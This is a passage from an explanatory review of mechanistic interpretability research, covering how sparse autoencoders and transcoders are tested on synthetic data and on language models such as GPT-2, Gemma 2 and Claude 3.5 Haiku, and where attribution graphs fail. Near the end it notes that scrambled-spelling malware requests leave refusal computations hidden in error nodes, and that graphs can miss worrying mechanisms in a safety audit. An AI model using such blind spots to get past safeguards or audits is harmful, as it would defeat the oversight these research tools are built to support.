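*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* later questioned the more basic assumption that all the computations in a layer use the same basis. In its thought experiment, a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit reads the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Another reads the "size" direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The elephant circuit has about 50 connections in a basis of attributes, and the size circuit has about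 1,000 in a dictionary of animals. Putting all 1,050 directions in one dictionary does not help, because the activations must then be divided between two descriptions of the same thing, and both circuits look complicated.

If this is right, allowing more features than dimensions would not be enough to fix the method. A commenter objected that the attributes are the real features in this example and the animals are just combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that a graph based only on attributes would still hide the circuits that treat particular animals as units. The example shows that a network could work this way, but not how often language models do.

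Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a common criticism of other methods, that a method examining one layer's activations in isolation may find patterns in the data that the model never uses. The Local Interaction Basis avoids at least part of this problem because it accounts for the effect on the next layer, but that was not enough to make it work on GPT-2.

The method worked better on toy networks than on language models, but the gap is smaller than the headline result suggests. The method clearly outperformed principal components on CIFAR-10, but on modular addition it mainly removed irrelevant directions, and it found clean modules only in a selected network. The team could see these shortcomings because they knew which frequencies to look for, an advantage they did not have on GPT-2.

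Several members of the team later switched from studying activations to studying weights. Bushnaq proposed first splitting the weights into simple circuits, then working out the features from the directions each circuit reads and writes. Bushnaq and others continued this work in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire, an interpretability company, summarised in May 2026.

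## Do sparse autoencoders recover the true features at realistic scale?

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Unlike the Local Interaction Basis, it can have more directions than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders find readable directions in models of many sizes, but they often miss most of the true features in synthetic tests, where researchers know what those features are.

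### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of n activations at one point in a model. An encoder turns x into a longer list, z, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are lists of constants. The m entries of z are the *latents*. Each latent has its own direction, which is a column of D, and m is often 16 to 64 times n. Training minimises the average of

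‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most latents at zero on any one input.

Training a sparse autoencoder should undo superposition because the true features give the sparsest description of the activations. Take five features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, with one active at a time at strength 1. A dictionary of the five true directions needs one latent per activation, for a penalty of 1. A dictionary of directions halfway between the true ones can also rebuild every activation perfectly, but it needs two latents of 0.62 each, for a penalty of 1.24. Training therefore favours the true directions. However, the loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, so if some other dictionary gives a sparser description than the model's features do, training will favour that one.

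Shi and colleagues explain in their survey of superposition that the L1 penalty also makes active latents too small, because training can lower the penalty by shrinking them and accepting a slightly worse reconstruction. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. *TopK* keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK* applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. *JumpReLU* sets a latent to zero when it falls below that latent's learned threshold. *Matryoshka* autoencoders require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages that part to hold general features.

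### From a handful of features to thousands

The first tests used synthetic data, for which researchers choose the features. Many had fewer than ten independent features, according to *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic moved to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found latents for features such as DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers soon trained autoencoders on far larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. These latents were readable, but nobody had a list of the models' true features to compare them with.

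Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on synthetic data at a more realistic scale. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions. They used 32 times as many features as dimensions, with 3,200 features that were each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features with varying strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

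When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers might accept as a fairly good score on a language model. An autoencoder can score well without finding the right directions because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can be combined in many ways to approximate any activation.

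In the second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100, closer to what researchers expect in language. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so training does little to make the autoencoders learn them.

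The features in this test are very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active features interfere with a given feature by about 0.44, compared with a signal of 1. The same calculation gave 0.16 for 100 other features in 4,096 dimensions, so a language model may be easier in this respect. But crowding can't fully explain the failures when features were equally frequent, because TopK succeeded on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active features for every input left less room for alternative solutions.

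### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues could not count recovered features in language models, so they fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and checked whether its scores fell. If a score measures how well training has found the model's features, it should be much lower for an autoencoder that could not learn them properly.

They made three such baselines. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. In the *frozen encoder*, the random weights that determine when each latent activates stay fixed while the decoder learns its directions. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

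The models were Gemma 2 2B, from Google, and Llama 3 8B. Both are open models, and far smaller than the leading production models. On Gemma, the dictionaries had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. Besides reconstruction, Korznikov and colleagues used three common tests:

- For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most. Another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent, so guessing scores 0.5.
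- Probing checks whether one latent, or a group of five, can identify a concept such as a text's language or sentiment.
- Editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris", say, with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

On interpretability, the headline result was 0.87 for a frozen version and 0.90 for a trained autoencoder. The other results below are for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma, with about 160 latents active at a time:

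| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract compares the trained autoencoder with whichever frozen version did best on each test. For probing, the frozen decoder scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. For editing, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. No single frozen version did about as well as the trained autoencoder on every test. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across both models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with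 one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

The gaps are still small, given that the comparison dictionaries are partly random. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, which may explain why the versions score almost the same when probed with the best single latent.

### How random are the frozen parts?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking result, but its directions are no longer random by the end of training. Each one must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can end up as 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature's direction, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude.

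Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees and reach a similarity of about 0.31 with such a feature. The editing score was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for a decoder frozen at the same kind of random starting directions, and explained variance was 0.69, compared with 0.43. Even a small turn can therefore hold a good deal of learned information. On probing, however, the completely frozen decoder scored slightly higher.

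This weakens the claim that random directions do as well as learned ones, but the objection to the scores still holds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any random starting direction is effectively zero, so the soft-frozen decoder would recover almost no features by the synthetic test's 0.8 standard. If it edits as well as a fully trained autoencoder, we can't conclude from a good editing score that the trained directions match the model's features.

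Shi and colleagues also caution that every baseline still trains some of its parts, such as thresholds and whichever matrix is not frozen. They add that the editing test was informative only in the middle of Gemma, because at the other two sites both the fully trained autoencoders and the baselines scored close to 0.5.

A more specific test did separate trained directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They checked whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of swapping in activations from a different prompt. Autoencoders with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also found that trained autoencoders reconstructed activations better than random-decoder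 ones, and with fewer latents, in every setting it tested, including layers of the vision model DINOv2.

Another control randomises the model instead of the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that latents from untrained transformers were about as interpretable as latents from trained ones. An untrained transformer's activations still reflect the words in its input, so latents can respond to recognisable kinds of text even though the model has learned nothing about language.

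The same control gave a very different result when researchers knew what to look for. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games, then tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. The best autoencoders scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a random transformer. On a stricter test of whether individual latents identified each fact about the board, the best autoencoders scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the random control. Linear probes trained to find these facts scored 0.98 on both tests. The autoencoders had therefore found some of what the model learned about the board, but missed much of it.

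Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general. The baselines show that poor directions can score well on these evaluations, but they don't show how good the trained directions are.

### Synthetic data with families of features

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data activated independently. In language, a feature for golden retrievers should be active only when a feature for dogs is, and features for related topics should often occur together.

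Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included both patterns in a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features are arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. Some features are weakly correlated, and feature frequencies vary widely. On average, 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an autoencoder with only 4,096 latents because they assume that real autoencoders always have fewer latents than the language model has features.

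They matched each latent to the feature it resembled most and measured how well it detected that feature with an F1 score, which falls when the latent is active without the feature or inactive when the feature is present. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, but their success shows that the information was there in a simple form.

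Several of the results resemble earlier findings on language models. In both settings, supervised probes beat autoencoders, Matryoshka autoencoders isolate concepts well despite relatively poor reconstruction, and letting more latents be active catches more of a feature's appearances but adds false positives.

The benchmark also showed that an autoencoder can improve reconstruction without finding the true features. *Matching pursuit* autoencoders choose their latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance while the other designs explained less, even though its directions matched the true features less well. It used the overlaps between features to fit the activations. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen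 only the better reconstruction.

All the features in this benchmark are linear directions, the case sparse autoencoders were designed for. Their failures here therefore show that they can go wrong even when every feature is linear. The benchmark does not test whether the features in language models are also linear, and some may be curved or spread over several dimensions.

The two groups disagree about which design best matches the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank Matryoshka first, but they did not test ordinary TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own autoencoders on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Korznikov and colleagues used a different matching score, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the training of their Matryoshka autoencoders. Either difference might explain why Matryoshka ranked first in one study and last in the other.

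### Can the benchmarks pick out a better autoencoder?

Researchers usually compare autoencoders on language models with SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six SAEBench evaluations by repeating each with different random seeds, tracking the scores during training and, where possible, comparing the scores with the known features in the synthetic benchmark.

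Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. The first takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data where all the doctors are male, ablates the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder for the synthetic version of this test, with 4,096 true directions and the exact strength of each feature, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. The second test measures whether ablating the latents for one category leaves related categories unaffected. With 500 latents ablated, scores on both tests fell as the autoencoders trained.

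The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. But even good tests often failed to detect small differences. Among four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds, only 7 of 34 measurements clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. A researcher who trains each design only once could easily choose one that scored best because of its seed.

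Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing tests against the synthetic features, because both tests require real language. The interpretability score and the main editing score each varied little between repeated runs. But Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained autoencoder on these same tests, so their repeatability does not show that they measure whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

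Agreement between training runs is another possible check, since autoencoders that recover the true features should find the same ones each time. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features were shared between runs. Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the latents in one small dictionary had a match in a second, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The level of agreement seems to depend on the dictionary and the standard for a match. Even strong agreement would not prove that the features are the true ones, because two runs can learn the same wrong features.

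### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Some errors arise because the training objective rewards a dictionary that differs from the true features. In *feature splitting*, several latents divide up what the model treats as one feature. For example, one relevant property in the Mary and John task is which name comes first. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders on GPT-2 small spread this property over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Finer latents might sometimes reflect real distinctions in the model, but they can also appear without any. Makelov and colleagues showed this with synthetic data that had only two true features, where a random dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

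*Absorption* causes a latent that otherwise looks accurate to miss some inputs. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responded to words beginning with S, but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the information about its first letter instead. When they ablated the "short" latent on that word, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply, while ablating any other latent had little effect.

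This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the directions for "begins with S" and "short" are at right angles and each feature has strength 1. With one latent for each feature, the word "short" activates both, for a penalty of 2. If the "short" latent's direction is instead the sum of the two, that latent can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself, for a penalty of 1. If every direction must have length 1, the penalty is 1.41, which is still lower than 2. A researcher who looks at the examples that activate the S latent most strongly would see a clean detector for S and could easily miss that it doesn't activate on "short".

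*Hedging* occurs when a dictionary is too small and a latent merges correlated features. Suppose features A and B are at right angles, occur together on 2% of inputs and occur alone on 1% each, and the dictionary has only one latent for them. Ignoring the constants b and c, a latent that points along A leaves an average squared error of 0.03. A latent that points halfway between A and B leaves 0.01, so training moves the latent toward the mixture. If A and B were just as common but independent, mixing them would lower the error by only about 3%. Shi and colleagues point out that a merged latent is not always a mistake, because the model itself may merge features that often occur together.

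The early tests could have detected splitting, which needs only a dictionary larger than the number of features. The features in their simple toy data were uncorrelated, so the tests could not have detected hedging between correlated features or this kind of absorption, which requires one feature to occur only when another does. Korznikov and colleagues' data have the same limitation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark includes the conditions for both errors, although it has no separate score for absorption.

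Early successes on synthetic data thus depended on the features being few, independent and about equally common. Changing only how often the features occurred cut TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%. A more realistic toy test can rule out a method that fails under favourable conditions. However, researchers cannot yet match the test to a language model, because they don't know how many features the model has or how often those features occur together.

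## Do circuit diagrams of large models show the real computation?

Even a correct list of features doesn't show how a model gets from its input to its answer, so researchers draw circuit diagrams. They have used these diagrams to correctly predict the effects of some interventions on a model in public use. But the diagrams leave out much of the computation, and a toy network shows that one of the main tools for drawing them can replace the real steps with different ones.

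### Finding a circuit by removing the rest

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding circuits in GPT-2 small. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and each can read what all the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, which gives about 32,000 connections. The researcher picks a behaviour and prepares pairs of prompts. In the best-known case, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model completes with "John". The corrupted prompt swaps a name so that the answer changes.

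In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the values of some connections with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model still outputs "John", those connections were unnecessary. The researcher prunes them and repeats the test until only necessary ones remain. Patching preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so the resulting circuit explains why the model outputs one name rather than the other, but it may not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

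Khadka scores the faithfulness of a circuit as

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut.

KL measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and KL_cut is its value when every connection is cut. If the circuit's KL is 0.2 and KL_cut is 4, then f = 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95.

A circuit can score well because it keeps a lot of the model, so Khadka adds three checks. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random set of the same number of connections should fail, and the circuit should contain the attention heads that people found by hand. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small on twelve behaviours and then applied it to seven new ones. For a simple logic puzzle, it returned a circuit of 1,175 connections that passed all three checks with f = 0.83. After a little more training on that puzzle, it returned one with 290 connections and f = 0.92. A circuit that passes the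 checks can therefore still include connections that don't matter.

### From GPT-2 small to a model with 70 billion parameters

Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out the circuit for the John and Mary sentences by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They found 26 attention heads that work in three main stages. Some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice, others pass this on and steer attention away from "Mary", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. It also contained backup heads, which took over the copying when the researchers ablated the heads that normally do it. Ablating a head can therefore change the output little even when the model was using that head.

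In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues used the same techniques to study how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind research model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Patching and related tools worked at this size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that directly promote the answer letter.

Explaining what those heads do was harder. On ordinary questions labelled A to D, the heads seemed to use a feature such as "second item in the list", and Lieberum and colleagues could compress the heads' inputs to a few dimensions without losing performance. The method had scaled, but this explanation covered only part of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced the letters with random labels.

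This result illustrates a general problem with circuits that researchers find using one family of prompts. If a model uses superposition, the same heads and neurons may take part in other computations that those prompts never trigger. The circuit may accurately describe how the model handles sentences about John and Mary but still be misleading about what its heads do in general. This problem is easier to avoid in a toy network, because its training task is narrow enough for researchers to test every kind of input it was built to handle.

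### A replacement for the MLPs

Attention heads and MLPs are large and do many jobs, so researchers have looked for smaller units. Sparse autoencoders provide them, but each autoencoder describes the activations at only one point. To trace how one autoencoder feature affects another, a researcher still has to account for the MLP between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) avoids this problem by using a transcoder, which takes the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features.

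Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer n is

ŷₙ = Σ Wₖ→ₙ zₖ,

where zₖ lists the active features in layer k, Wₖ→ₙ contains the directions in which they write to layer n, and the sum runs over all layers up to n. Training minimises the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty,

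λ Σ tanh(s‖w‖z),

where z is a feature's activation, w joins everything it writes to all layers into one long list, and λ and s are constants. This penalty becomes important below.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model then in public use. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the largest one on the research model.

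They build the diagram for a given prompt in several steps:

1. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's features. On the research model, this *replacement model* predicted the same next token as the original for about half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record where each head directs its attention, along with the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations. They freeze both at the recorded values.
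3. At every layer and token, they add an *error node*, which contains the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
4. They calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output. This gives an *attribution graph*.
5. They prune the graph, group similar features by hand and give the groups names such as "Texas".

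Freezing makes the fourth step simple because the direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. The sum of these effects determines whether the later feature becomes active. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the later feature adds 1 to that sum.

After the third step, the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The error nodes are defined to guarantee this match, so it is not strong evidence that the two models compute the same way. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, the error node adds 2. If a useless transcoder predicts 0, the error node adds 5 and the match is just as exact. Even a perfect prediction would show only that the transcoder and the MLP agree on this input. They may reach the same number in different ways and disagree once something changes.

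Ameisen and colleagues make this point themselves and treat their graphs as hypotheses. To test one, they change features inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

### What the graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Dallas, for Texas and for "say a capital", which together led to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

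*ADAG* (2026) notes that people have found very similar circuits for this question in Haiku, another closed model and Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues built the Llama circuit from ordinary neurons, without a transcoder. The Texas step is less likely to be a product of the tool because two quite different methods found it, although they found it in different models.

The method also revealed steps that are not apparent from the output. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features there altered the final word, but changing them at other tokens did not. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

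Addition gave the clearest sign of modules. One set of features worked out the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size, and the two operated fairly independently. Ameisen and colleagues could check these features unusually well because they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled several features when relying only on example texts. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded specifically to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Few other topics let researchers try every input, so similar mistakes in other graphs could easily go unnoticed.

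Some of the intervention results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, where agreement isn't guaranteed.

### How often does the method work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they tried and what they counted as satisfying, but it suggests that the method usually failed to explain what they wanted to know. Their published examples come from the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

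Attention is one of the main reasons that circuit diagrams are incomplete. The graph includes the information that heads move between tokens but not why they move it, because the attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had studied a similar task in Chinchilla by examining the heads directly, so the newer method explains less than the older one on this kind of question.

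Error nodes can hide parts of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could see that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them. This failure is a problem for safety work because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text.

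The graphs also omit inactive features, although the fact that a feature is inactive can explain the model's output. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that these features are off and what turned them off.

Feature splitting affects transcoders too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. Grouping features by hand gets around this, but it takes work and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

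Pruning discards still more of the computation. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that none of the important inputs came from error nodes or pruned nodes. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness across whole graphs instead of selected examples. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, particularly in the size of the effects. They were also worse for larger transcoders, even though the additional features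 improved the reconstruction.

For the same reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method in a safety audit. Researchers can test any worrying mechanism it finds, but they learn little if it finds nothing, because there is a good chance that it missed the relevant computation.

### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

Parts missing from a circuit diagram are visible as error nodes or gaps. But if a transcoder predicts every output correctly through a different mechanism from the model's, the diagram shows no sign of the difference. Researchers have shown how this happens in networks whose mechanism they know.

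In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input vector separately. By default, the transcoder learned the right features, two for each entry. Olah then repeated one input vector, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, many times in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this whole vector and produced the whole answer.

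The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the correct mechanism needs three active features for the repeated input, and the memorised one needs only one. But the network itself had memorised nothing.. Raising the first of the three 1s slightly changes only the network's first output, whereas the memorising feature changes all three. Text from the web contains many repeated passages, so a transcoder of a language model might memorise some that the model handles by general rules.

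Olah found that the problem nearly disappeared after adding a training term that penalises the transcoder when small changes in the input affect its output differently from the network's. Olah calls the work very preliminary and expects that the transcoder should not exactly match a network in superposition, because some of the network's responses are only interference.

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input, which limits how far it can depart from the model's real computation. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested one on a small network that computes a Boolean function (a rule for combining true and false inputs) in several steps. The transcoder represented the circuit as a sum of one-step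 circuits that gave the same outputs, which the paper attributes to a commonly used kind of sparsity penalty.

As a smaller example, suppose a network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes p, which is 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its second layer computes y, which is 1 only when p and x₃ are both 1. The real circuit has two steps, because the network needs p to compute y.

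A faithful transcoder has one feature in the first layer that writes p and one in the second layer that reads p and writes y. A cross-layer transcoder can instead put both of its features in the first layer. One is active when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, and it writes p. The other is active when all three inputs are 1, and it writes both p and y. Both versions reproduce both layers perfectly on all eight possible inputs, but they differ in how many features are active:

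| Inputs (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Faithful version | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues increases when a feature writes to more layers, but not enough to prevent this. If every write has size 1, the feature that writes both p and y has a combined length of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, while two separate features have a total length of 2. The tanh in the penalty flattens out for larger values, which increases the single feature's advantage. Since the reconstruction is perfect either way, the penalty pushes training towards the version with the wrong steps.

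If a researcher erases p between the two layers, the real network outputs y = 0. But the one-step diagram predicts that y will still be 1, because it has no connection from p to y.

Separate transcoders for each layer could not take this shortcut, because a feature in the first layer could not write y. But they could still be wrong. If the inputs are still in the residual stream, the second layer's transcoder could compute y from x₁, x₂ and x₃ and ignore p.

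The workshop paper also compared the two types of transcoder on small open language models and found that they sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. This evidence is preliminary because nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so either account could be wrong. But Ameisen and colleagues had seen a related effect on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The researchers consider this merging an advantage when the layers only repeat and strengthen one feature, but note that it can hide real interactions between features, such as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other.

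In this case, a toy network exposed a fault in a tool that researchers were already using on a production model. The fault removes intermediate steps, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas step in Haiku, which the interventions also support. But when a graph lacks an intermediate step, it is hard to tell whether the transcoder skipped it or the model computed the answer directly, as language models seem to do for some two-step facts.

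### Do the features survive a change of wording?

An exact match on one prompt would mean more if the replacement also stayed close to the original model on similar prompts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests this for sparse autoencoders and single-layer transcoders, but not for cross-layer transcoders. It uses five open models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, all far smaller than the leading production models.

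They first took the 20 most active features on a sentence and checked how many remained in the top 20 when they reworded it. They measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 if the sets are identical, and two sets of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. These are some of the results, averaged over layers:

| Model and tool | One word replaced by a synonym | All content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
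|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% when one word is replaced with a synonym and 95% when a sentence is rephrased. Both figures come from the least stable layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the worst case in the study. The other results are milder, but even a score of 0.54 means that about 6 of the top 20 features changed.

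The test relies on the model's computation staying the same when the wording changes, which is doubtful. Dictionary synonyms often change the meaning. In Ladner and Althoff's example, the features shifted from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. GPT-2's predicted next token also changed for 21% of the single-synonym versions. When the model's computation changes, a faithful tool should show different features. The overlap scores therefore reflect instability in both the tool and the model, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge.

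The second part of their work avoids this problem by comparing each tool directly with the model. They collect a layer's activations for many rewordings of a sentence and enclose them in a continuous region. A verification program then proves an upper limit, δ, on the tool's error anywhere in that region. For a transcoder, the error is the largest difference between any number in its output and the corresponding number in the MLP's output. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on the worst error, so the true worst error lies between the two limits.

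In the first layer of GPT-2, the proven upper limit on the autoencoder's error was typically below 1, about as much as rewording changed the model's own activations. The errors were larger in later layers, and the lower limits on the error rose too, so overly conservative upper limits can't explain the trend. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to keep the proven error small. This cut the upper limit by about 90% and reduced the number of active features to about 14 on average. Yet they could prove that a feature would stay in place under rewording for only two or three of the top 20, which they attribute to the instability of GPT-2 itself.

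These are real guarantees, but they cover less than the paper's claims about verifying mechanisms suggest. Each proof covers one layer and a region of activations built from sampled rewordings. The region includes mixtures of activations that might not come from any sentence, and it may miss rewordings outside the sample. Combining the proofs into a guarantee for the whole model would require larger regions, about five times larger at the sixth layer of GPT-2.

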